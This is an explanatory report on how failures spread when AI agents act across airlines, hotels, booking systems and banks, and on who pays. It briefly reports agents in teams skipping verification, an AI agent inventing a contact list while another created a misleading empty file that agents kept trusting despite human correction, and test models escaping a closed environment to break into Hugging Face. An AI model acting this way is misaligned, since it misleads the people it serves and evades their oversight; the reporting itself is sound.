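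Agents may also check less because other agents are working on the same job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same software tasks, with all agents running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit. The researchers made it impossible to do both so they could see which goal the agents gave up. They ran most set-ups about 30 times.

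With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In another task, building a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, the gap was smallest with Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 with the other models. A firm therefore cannot infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from tests of the same team on a different task.

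The records of the sepsis task suggest that the gap arose because agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this "diffusion of responsibility", a term from research on why people in groups fail to help in an emergency. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Peer review among the agents did not reliably help in either task, as expected from the arithmetic of shared blind spots when all the reviewers run on one model.

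The experiment covered only Claude models, and writing software is very different from rebooking passengers. But customer service divides responsibility in a similar way. The hotel's agent manages rooms, and nobody has told it to check whether the airline has really paid a refund. Simply telling every agent to look beyond its own task would not be safe, because an agent that interferes with other firms' decisions can also do harm.

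### Does it matter how agents are connected?

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of agent team, using the same tools and computing budget for each. They tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and task. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate parts, teams with a coordinator scored 81% higher than single agents. On planning tasks where each step depends on the last, all four kinds of team scored 39% to 70% lower than single agents. On WorkBench, probably the closest of the six tests to customer service, teams scored from 11% lower to 6% higher.

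This study's figures for error growth, 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked separately and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator that checked their work, estimate the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, so if a single agent failed in 10% of cases, a team would fail in about 11–13%. The 17.2-fold figure is also weak evidence about hand-offs between firms, because the agents in that team never exchanged messages and the software just joined their answers together.

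According to the studies that *ToMAS* reviews, simpler set-ups generally outperform teams of agents that cost the same. Even agents that exchange messages successfully often fail to combine the information each one has. A firm can respond by having one agent handle each case from start to finish. The airline and the hotel can do this only if one lets the other's agent control its bookings.

### When the agent hands over to a person

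If an agent passes cases to staff only when its confidence is low, staff won't see the mistakes it makes confidently. Suppose it gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and reports low confidence in 60 of those. Staff can correct the 60 before they cause harm, but they learn of the other 40 only when customers complain. None of the three agents in the flight example had a reason to report low confidence, because each had a clear status and a rule that matched it. The first person to notice the problem may be the receptionist who has to tell the passenger there is no room.

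By then the receptionist needs the history of the case. If the agent passes on only its own summary, such as "trip refunded, room cancelled", the receptionist starts from the same mistake. A full transcript is safer but takes longer to read. In the earlier outage example, staff could handle 3,600 cases an hour and received 3,000 an hour on an ordinary day. If piecing together lost context made each case take 25% longer, they could handle only 2,880 an hour, and a queue would build up every day even without an outage.

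Customers can be sent from firm to firm without a resolution when every firm's record appears to be in order. The hotel's staff see a valid cancellation based on a message from the airline. The airline's staff see a rejected claim for an upgrade fee, which has nothing to do with a room. The card issuer's staff see a dispute that ended because the airline had approved a refund. Each can reasonably tell the passenger to contact one of the others.

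The formula for spreading errors also applies here. If each contact sends the customer elsewhere with probability R, the customer needs 1/(1 − R) contacts on average. That is two contacts when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. This passenger will be sent elsewhere every time (R = 1) until someone compares all three records.

Suppliers' counts of resolved cases can hide these errors. If a supplier counts every case its agent closes as resolved, the cancelled room and the closed dispute both count as successes. Such counts are useful only alongside the number of customers who raise the same problem again, whether with the same firm or a different one.

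More human review does not solve the problem by itself. Reid and colleagues warn that people who review many automated decisions tend to trust them too much, tire of approving them and eventually lose the skill to judge them. In a Time opinion piece, *Why AI Makes Customer Service Worse*, Berman (2026) argues that efficient algorithms cannot replace human empathy and judgment. A sympathetic receptionist could find the passenger a sofa for the night, but to fix the underlying error would need to see what the airline meant by "approved" and have the authority to act on it.

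### Do firms have to connect their agents for this to happen?

Most of these experiments involve several agents working together, but few firms have yet connected their agents to anyone else's. One could therefore object that the flight example describes a future risk, and that firms today should worry more about hand-offs from agents to staff.

But customers' own agents can link firms that are not otherwise connected. The passenger's assistant might read the airline's "refund approved" email, treat the trip as cancelled and ask the hotel's agent to cancel the room. The hotel's agent would receive a valid request that appeared to come from the guest.

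Errors can also spread through shared records, without a direct message between agents. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested it was the list. Other agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the contacts, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. The four agents ran on different models, but this did not stop the error from spreading.

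This is only one case, and it involved models that are now old and agents with much more freedom than a hotel's. Shared customer systems normally keep firms' records separate, so a wrong entry is more likely to mislead the same firm's other agents, such as its billing agent, than to pass from the airline to the hotel. Customers' own agents are more likely to carry errors between firms, but there is little evidence yet of how often they do.

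An assistant that misreads one email spoils one trip, and the hotel can usually fix the problem. The harm becomes systemic if a popular assistant misreads the same wording for everyone. If an airline emailed "refund approved" to 10,000 passengers after a storm, the assistant could mistakenly cancel thousands of bookings at hotels the airline has never dealt with.

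## What happens when many agents act on the same signal at once?

After a storm, each stranded passenger's agent is right to request a hotel room immediately, but the booking system may be unable to answer them all. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach". Each request is reasonable, but together they exceed the system's capacity, even though another way of sharing that capacity would have worked.

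A single burst of requests soon passes. Lasting trouble requires feedback, where the result of the agents' actions gives them a reason to act again.

### Retries that keep a booking system down

Suppose a booking system can complete 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 800. An agent whose request fails tries again a minute later. Turning a request away takes a tenth as much work as completing one. If L requests arrive in a minute, and L is more than 1,000, the system completes

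(1,000 − 0.1 × L) ÷ 0.9

At 2,800 requests a minute, it completes 800, which just matches the number of new ones. Above that, it falls further behind every minute.

If the system stops for two minutes, it receives 2,400 requests when it returns, of which 1,600 are retries. It completes 844 in the first minute and catches up in about 15 minutes. If it stops for three minutes, it receives 3,200 requests and completes only 756 in the first minute. Within half an hour, it does nothing but turn requests away.

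Longer waits between attempts would prevent this. If agents wait five minutes on average, they retry only a fifth of the failed requests in any one minute, and the system can recover from a stop of up to 12 minutes. The waits also have to vary, because agents that fail at the same time and all wait exactly five minutes will retry at the same time. A firm can set these waits in the harness, so they do not depend on the model's judgement.

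A second booking system helps only if some agents move to it and others stay. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two simulated servers. Server A could take six jobs a round, and server B could take two. When the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and could see the previous round's traffic, all 16 chose A. The ten that A rejected then all moved to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. Without the traffic figures, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

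In another test, nine agents had one round left to choose between two servers, A and B, which could complete eight jobs between them. The agents learned that A had just recovered from a failure. Four of the five models sent nearly every request to A, so they completed about six jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.9 jobs on average. If each agent had chosen A at random with a probability of 74%, the average would have been 7.4.

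Ezaki and colleagues then put a different random number in each agent's prompt, without saying how to use it. The average number of completed jobs rose from 6.0 to 7.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 for Gemini, but hardly changed for Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In a follow-up test where all nine agents got the same number, Sol completed only 5.1 jobs, so the benefit came from the differences between agents.

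This is the closest experiment to the booking example, but its agents had identical prompts. Passengers' agents have prompts with different names, budgets and destinations, which might spread them out as the random numbers did. The servers also used no capacity to reject requests, so the experiment could not produce the collapse described above. Crowding stopped causing losses when only six jobs were waiting, or when the agents had one more round. A hotel system with spare rooms and a few hours to fill them can therefore tolerate a lot of crowding.

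### When every customer's agent sees the same price

Suppose an airline cuts a fare by $30, and its rules let people who have already booked claim the difference. Perhaps 5% of the 40,000 passengers who qualify would notice and claim, costing the airline $60,000. If 80% have an agent that watches prices and claims for them, the airline gets 32,000 claims within the hour and owes $960,000. The passengers were always entitled to the money, but the airline had relied on most of them not claiming it.

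If staff have to handle the claims, delays create more work because agents ask about claims that haven't been answered. Suppose staff can handle 14,400 extra claims or questions a day, and each takes the same time. If every agent asks once a day, the first day brings 32,000 questions, and staff who answer questions first never reach the claims. If every agent asks once a week, about 4,600 questions arrive on the first day, and staff clear all the claims in three days. The airline could avoid the problem by paying everyone automatically, or by publishing each claim's status where agents can read it.

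Switching between firms creates a different loop. Two hotels offer free cancellation, and one cuts its price by $5. Agents cancel rooms at the other hotel and rebook at the cheaper one. The emptier hotel's pricing software then cuts its price by $10, and the agents move the bookings back. Guests benefit at first, but neither hotel can plan its staffing, and both have a reason to end free cancellation. A $20 cancellation fee would stop the loop, because no agent would move a guest to save $5 or $10.

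Free cancellation is a shared resource that heavy use can destroy. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a test of how agents manage such resources. In one version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and then talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below five tons.

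The best of 15 models, GPT-4o, sustained the shared resource for 12 months in only 53% of runs. Communication between agents reduced overuse by 21%. Newer models do better in the basic game, and GPT-5 sustained the resource in all five runs in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026).

Groups of agents that can make binding rules still struggle when resources are scarce. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let some groups of agents that relied on a lake for food write and vote on such rules. When the lake could feed everyone, these groups avoided starvation in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for groups without this power. When it could not, the rates were 2.5% and zero, respectively.

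GovSim differs considerably from customer service. Its agents have information about what the others took and can negotiate every month, whereas passengers' agents usually have no information about each other. But an airline, unlike GovSim's lake, can protect itself by changing its refund rules overnight.

Surges of claims have so far built up slowly. *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, 2026) attributes a rise in US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau complaints to people filing with AI's help. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes a similar "AI clog" at UK public bodies. In both cases people decided when to complain, whereas agents that monitor prices could all file claims in the same hour. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* (2026) reports that some consumers already use agents to save money.

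### When bank customers' agents read the same news

A bank run has the most dangerous feedback of the three cases. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It holds $10 million in cash and $95 million in bonds, which would fetch only 85% of their value in a hurried sale. After bad news, customers' agents start withdrawing money. The bank pays the first $10 million from cash and then sells bonds at a loss.

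The bank can repay everyone if withdrawals total no more than about $38 million. Beyond that, its remaining bonds are worth less than its remaining deposits. An agent that expects others to withdraw more than this is right to withdraw first, even if it thinks the bank was sound that morning.

Todd Phillips made an early version of the argument about AI in a 2024 Roosevelt Institute brief, *The Risks of Generative AI Agents to Financial Services*, reasoning that agents with similar algorithms and training data may react to news almost identically. On 16 November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that agents might turn a loss of confidence into a bank run within minutes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026). Barr also said that major banks already see software agents trying to act inside customers' accounts.

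Bank runs were already fast before AI agents. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Banks Must Prepare for a High-Speed Run on Deposits* (2026).

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running on the same model in any given run. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, which the simulation used to decide at random whether it withdrew. The bank would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of 35 runs. It failed in every run with four of the seven models tested, and in none with DeepSeek's.

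Failures fell to 26% when depositors could form coalitions whose members' money was locked in. Coalitions worked better than having the bank pay depositors who stayed, partly because promising those payments weakened the bank's finances. Savings accounts that require notice before a withdrawal have a similar effect in practice.

Fu and colleagues deliberately set the bank's finances near the point where it could either survive or fail, so the 77% is not a forecast. Real banks also have deposit insurance. In the *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulation, 81% of uninsured depositors withdrew, compared with 35% of insured ones. Insurance therefore slows a run but may not stop it if agents also move insured money, for instance to avoid losing access to it for a few days.

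For now, few agents can move deposits freely. *Banks are closing the door to AI agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that US banks are limiting them. Experts in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) point to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. That inertia may not last, because an agent that does the paperwork removes much of the reason for it.

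### Would one agent for everyone do better?

In all three cases, each agent serves one customer and nobody manages the agents' combined effect. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared this arrangement with a single agent serving all the users. They built 77 scenarios in four settings where users compete for something scarce. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 in three of these settings, when the separate agents could message each other.

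| Setting | Measure | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers share a queue for releasing software | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, with details spread over several calls | Patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

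In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings. The single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent had not read it when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 then honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the block.

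The clinic resembles customer service more than a fish lake or a trading floor does. Each of the 17 to 52 callers had a separate agent, and all the agents worked on one calendar. Opus 5's agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The separate agents' failures did not come from all rushing for the same slot. Instructions to book the same day, use information from relatives and finish before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5's separate agents across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. Separate agents can therefore do well if they follow good shared rules.

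After the storm, the hotel could coordinate the requests itself by collecting them for five minutes and then allocating the rooms all at once. This would also remove the reward for asking first. Passengers might object that the hotel's agent has no duty to any one of them, and no single hotel could do this for a whole city.

### Do better models make a shared system less stable?

Ross and colleagues report that the more capable models in their trading scenarios acted more alike. In their simulated market, an asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Each run mixed random traders with agents that all used the same model and received a rough estimate of the true value.

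When the agents also read ordinary market commentary, every order they placed pushed the price in the right direction. In other runs, they read eight comments per round claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In a market made up only of AI agents, the share of orders that then went in the right direction was 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is a more capable model than Haiku, but its share was below the 50% expected by chance.

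This only partly supports the argument. The link between capability and similar behaviour comes from the trading scenarios, not the market runs, which used only three models. That is too few to separate the effect of capability from other differences, such as how aggressively each model trades. The clearest danger is a false signal that every agent reads, and using a better model doesn't guarantee protection against it.

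Research on crowding suggests why skill alone may not help. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) reviews the El Farol problem, named after a bar that is pleasant only when it is not full. Groups use the bar well when their members behave differently from one another, even if each member is simple. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that the effect of more sophisticated agents depends on the capacity available per agent. However, it tested seven very small models that no firm would now use to serve customers.

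The market results apply poorly to refunds, because a refund agent doesn't set a price that every other agent sees in the next round. They apply better to hotels, because demand changes hotel prices and agents respond to those prices.

### A fictional cascade in July 2028

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on the security researcher Bruce Schneier's website, tells a fictional story about how simultaneous action could spread far beyond one industry. In the story, a small bug stops a company that manages internet traffic, and within days hundreds of people have died and stock markets have lost trillions of dollars. The essay says experts will probably dispute the details, so the individual steps need checking.

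| Step in the story | Nearest precedent | What the story assumes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug at one provider stops many large internet services | Outages in October and November 2025 | Very little | A quick repair |
| Firms' agents start servers at other clouds | Software that switches providers automatically | Firms have copies of their data there and let agents spend freely | Spending limits and caps on new servers |
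| Agents at those clouds mistake the surge for an attack and block customers | A supplier's defences blocked legitimate OpenAI traffic in July 2026 | Several clouds make this mistake together | Staff who override the defences |
| Firms switch to their own servers, and power companies' agents order blackouts | None given | The extra demand far exceeds what the failed services stop using | Reserve power and firms' own generators |
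| Millions of driverless vehicles stop and trap ambulances | None given | The vehicles cannot continue without the cloud | Vehicles that can drive offline |
| Small investors' agents throw markets into chaos | The 2010 Flash Crash, which briefly erased nearly $1 trillion | Millions of people let agents trade without approval | Trading halts |

The first three steps are plausible and would be enough to stop customer service at many firms. The power cuts are the least plausible step. When work moves between data centres, the drop in electricity demand at one partly offsets the rise at the other, and firms would need a great many idle servers to cause a shortage.

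If each of the five steps after the first fault had an even chance, the whole chain would follow that fault about 3% of the time. Those chances are invented, and the steps are not independent, since a power cut would make every later step more likely. Still, a six-step story can seem more probable than it is because each step follows naturally from the last.

### The outages of November 2026

When failures happen close together, people can easily infer a common cause. In mid-November 2026, US airlines had to ground flights, emails failed to arrive, and Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the same week. Some people suspected an AI-driven attack. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials had ruled out a coordinated cyberattack. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government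 and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages, and that Microsoft said AI had not caused its own.

AI played an indirect part in some of the outages. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that firms rush to install fixes, and a faulty fix can stop a working system. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team told Fortune that such fixes had contributed to the bank outages and to one at the National Security Agency. In a sense, these organisations were responding to the same signal, but people approved the changes, and no firm's agent set off another's.

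Clusters of outages also happen by chance. If 50 well-known organisations each had two noticeable outages a year, independently of one another, an average week would have about two outages, but two or three weeks a year would have five or more. To show that agents had caused a cluster, investigators would need logs of one firm's agents changing their behaviour after another firm's failure, and evidence that traffic between the two firms rose.

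### How much harm could this do?

There are good reasons to think the harm would be limited. Most errors in customer service are small, and firms can reverse them. An airline can correct a refund or reissue a ticket, and a hotel can usually find another room. Problems also spread slowly, because few firms have connected their agents to other firms' agents, and many refunds take days to arrive. A firm that notices something unusual can switch its agent off within minutes and send customers to a web form or to staff.

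Ordinary business practices such as cancellation fees, transfer limits and waits between retries also dampen the feedback. They existed long before language models, and firms that lose money in a surge have a strong incentive to add more. The most alarming experiments used games that researchers had set up to be close to failure. There is no confirmed case in which customers' agents, each working properly, brought down a firm's service by acting together. Such surges are probably not a serious risk for hotels, shops and most travel.

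A firm can switch off only its own agent, so an off switch can't stop a surge that comes from outside, such as 32,000 customers' agents claiming a refund or depositors' agents emptying a bank. The firm can block those agents only if it can tell them from people, and blocking them may also shut out customers who are entitled to their money.

A firm that switches off its own agent also needs staff to take over the work. If they can only just handle an ordinary day, a few hours without the agent can create a backlog that takes more than a day to clear. From 1 January, businesses in California must try to connect a customer with a person within 15 minutes or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Such a rule helps an individual customer who is stuck with a chatbot, but it doesn't add staff for a day when everyone asks for a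 person at once.

Delays matter more for some services than for others. A hotel guest can wait until Monday for a corrected bill, but someone who needs a repeat prescription or has run out of prepaid electricity cannot, and may have no other supplier. Even for these urgent services, an hour's delay may do little harm, but three days could do a great deal.

Irreversible payments remove the remaining protection. An airline has some chance of recovering a refund that its agent sent to the wrong card, but if the agent used an instant transfer, the recipient may have spent the money before the airline notices. A bank that has sold its bonds at a loss to meet withdrawals cannot recover that loss by switching off an agent, even if the news that started the run turns out to be false.

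## Who is responsible, and who pays, when a failure crosses several firms?

When a loss can't be reversed, someone has to bear it. If a firm's agent misleads one of the firm's customers, it is fairly clear who should pay. It becomes less clear with each additional company whose software contributed.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. The airline's chatbot wrote that passengers who had already travelled could claim its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the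 reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

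The claim succeeded as negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The award was C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

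The ruling leaves much unsettled. As Business Law Today points out, it came from a tribunal rather than a court. Air Canada said that its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether such terms can excuse a firm from its chatbot's mistakes. Air Canada also did not explain how the chatbot worked. The conversation took place before ChatGPT was released, so the chatbot may have followed a script rather than used a language model.

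Proof was easy because Moffatt had a screenshot, the correct policy was on another page, and one company ran both.

### What each extra company adds

The passenger whose refund the airline's agent marked "approved" has a harder case, because five companies may have contributed to the loss. The hotel's agent treated "approved" as final and cancelled the room, and the passenger paid, say, $240 for another.

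| Company | What it might have done wrong | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | Never told its agent that "approved" only meant ready for review | The airline's instructions and policy documents |
| Agent supplier | Built software that sent the status to the hotel before the review | The supplier's records of prompts and tool calls |
| Model developer | Trained a model that leaves important details out of messages | The developer's tests, and reruns of the same prompt |
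| Customer system | Used one field for both provisional and final decisions | The platform's history of changes |
| Hotel | Let its agent cancel a paid room without asking the guest | The hotel's instructions and its agent's records |

Each company could be right that the loss would not have happened without another company's mistake. Several mistakes can meet this "but for" test of causation at once, so the test does not determine how to divide the cost.

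The model's contribution to a failure is the hardest to establish. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, suggests that investigators rerun the prompt on the model without the supplier's software, then check the documents the agent retrieved and the instructions it received. But a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it makes the mistake in 2% of runs, an investigator needs about 150 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Even then, the reruns would show only that the model can make this mistake, not that it did so on the night of the cancelled flight.

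Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a legal study from Queen Mary University of London, notes that a model's plausible account of its reasoning may not match how it reached the decision.

An investigation like this could cost thousands of dollars, far more than the $240 at stake. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify one. If the same fault stranded 10,000 passengers, the total loss of $2.4 million would justify it, but only if somebody combined the claims.

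### No shared record

Attribution means establishing which agent, and which firm behind it, caused an outcome. In the flight example, each firm's log covers only its own part. The three logs may share no case number, and the firms may keep them for different lengths of time. If an agent acted on text from an outside website, that text may have changed since.

A firm that suspects its own agent of causing the failure also has a reason to keep its findings private. Trout and colleagues warn that companies sometimes conceal the results of an investigation because they could become evidence of negligence.

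Whether anyone can combine the firms' records depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, shared environments where several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. A firm that runs every agent can read all the logs. Firms in a shared marketplace can agree in advance to disclose theirs. When a passenger's own assistant contacts a hotel over the open internet, there may be no one with the right to see both sides' logs.

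Companies with no contract between them have already had this problem. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agents' actions, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide it, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The agents were not customer-facing, but a hotel harmed by the agent of someone it has no contract with would be in much the same position.

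### The legal routes in December 2026

Customers can often rely on their contract instead of working out which firm caused the failure. If a hotel does not provide the room it promised, the guest need not prove whose software was at fault. Consumer law adds to this protection. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 can make what a trader tells a consumer about a service part of the contract, if the consumer took it into account. EU rules on package holidays make the organiser responsible for the hotel and the flight, even when other companies provide them.

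The companies must then settle the cost among themselves, and their contracts usually favour the supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event, and other model developers offer similar terms, as CSIS reports. Several developers make an exception for intellectual property claims against their customers, which they promise to cover, but this exception does not apply to a cancelled booking.

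Suppose 400 hotels each pay a supplier $12,000 a year, and a fault in the underlying model costs each hotel $100,000. If the supplier caps its liability at one year's fees, as OpenAI does, the hotels can recover at most $4.8 million of their $40 million loss. If the model developer has the same cap and the supplier paid it $2 million that year, the supplier can recover at most $2 million from the developer.

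| Company | Share of the $40 million loss |
|---|---|
| 400 hotels | $35.2 million (88%) |
| Agent supplier | $2.8 million (7%) |
| Model developer | $2 million (5%) |

The developer whose model caused the loss therefore pays the least. CSIS reports that even large firms often accept such terms because only a handful of companies sell the most capable models.

A negligence claim does not require a contract, but the claimant must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. US courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably prevent, a test known as the Hand formula. Suppose it costs the hotel five cents to have its agent ask a guest to confirm a cancellation. If one in 1,000 cancellations is a mistake that costs the guest $240, asking prevents an average of 24 cents of harm per cancellation, so a hotel that doesn't ask looks careless. This comparison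 is much harder for a new kind of model error, because nobody knows beforehand how likely the error is.

Courts in England and the United States are also reluctant to award purely financial losses in negligence when the two sides have no contract. Negligent misrepresentation is an exception, but the claimant must have relied on a statement. Moffatt relied on what the airline told him, whereas a stranded passenger has no statement from the model's developer. The hotel might have a statement to rely on, because the airline's agent sent it the word "approved". *Moffatt* does not settle whether a hotel can reasonably rely on a message that no person wrote or read.

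The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes claims much easier to prove, but mainly for losses that customer service rarely causes. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A company that presents a product as its own by putting its name on it counts as a manufacturer, which might include an airline that brands an agent it bought.

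The maker of a defective component, which could be the model, is also liable. Once a claim is plausible, defendants must disclose relevant evidence, or the court presumes the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant only has to show that a defect or its causal link to the damage is likely. A claimant can recover the full amount from any one of several liable companies, and no contract can limit this right. These rules would remove most of the passenger's difficulties with five companies and separate logs.

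But the directive does not cover the passenger's loss. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss or corruption of data, unless the property or data were for professional use. It also covers financial losses that result from these harms, but not a missing refund or the price of another room by itself. Only individuals can claim for their own losses, so the hotel cannot. For example, a passenger might have a claim if a faulty agent deleted their private photographs, but a hotel would have none if the agent deleted its customer records.

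Wrong advice may fall outside the directive, because information is not a product, as the law firm Goodwin's *EU Updates its Product Liability Regime* (2025) explains. Courts will have to decide whether an agent's false statement is information or the result of defective software.

EU countries must put the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by August, and twelve others had drafts. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove under national law, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

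US courts have begun to let claims against suppliers go ahead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company that sold screening software to employers. A July 2024 ruling let the case proceed, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, and in May 2025 the court allowed other applicants to join an age-discrimination claim. That same month, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google, as an alleged supplier of part of the technology. The parties later agreed to settle. These rulings did not find the suppliers liable, and the cases involved discrimination and death, which are very different harms from a lost hotel booking.

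### Should the firm that runs the agent answer for everything?

The Casualty Actuarial Society cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin for the view that the company behind an agent is responsible for it. In customer service, this would mean that the airline or hotel pays, whoever built the software. The customer knows which firm to claim from and does not need to understand how the agent works. The firm chose the agent, profits from it and can set limits on what it does. After paying the customer, it can try to recover the money from its suppliers.

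But contracts may block this recovery, which leaves the company best able to prevent a fault with little reason to do so. Suppose a developer could fix a model's fault for $100,000, while 400 hotels would each have to spend $5,000 to guard against it. If only the hotels are liable, the developer saves $100,000 and the hotels together spend $2 million. The hotels could in theory pay the developer to fix the fault, but they would have to discover it, find each other and agree on how to share the bill.

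Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility should reflect what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. For example, a developer knows more about its model's weaknesses, while a hotel knows more about how it will use the agent. Reed and colleagues would still hold the firm that uses the agent mainly responsible. They discuss regulatory duties, but the same reasoning applies to compensation. Microsoft funded the research, though the conclusion would put more responsibility on suppliers like Microsoft.

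Holding each firm liable for what it controlled is fairer, but a court can do so only if it knows who controlled what, and firms usually lack the joined records needed to show this. The two views can be combined if the customer can recover everything from the firm that ran the agent, and that firm can recover the cost of a supplier's fault from the supplier, without a cap. The customer would then not have to wait while the companies argue. But suppliers would charge more to cover the risk, and a small supplier that owed money to 400 hotels might go bankrupt before it paid them.

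### Why a shared failure is hard to insure

Firms usually insure against losses they cannot afford, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes losses from agents as "still not clearly assigned, priced, or transferred".

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year whether the losses are independent or all happen together. But if they all happen together, the insurer needs much more money available in a bad year. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200.

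| | Independent losses | All losses together |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Usual year | About ten claims | No claims |
| Cost the insurer must be able to survive | About $19 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond the average cost | About $9 million | $990 million |
| Price per policy if investors want 8% a year on that capital | About $10,700 | About $89,200 |

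A hotel might pay $10,700 for cover that costs the insurer $10,000 on average, but few would pay $89,200. The higher price reflects the cost of keeping nearly $1 billion ready for a loss that comes once a century, not greed by the insurer or a less reliable agent.

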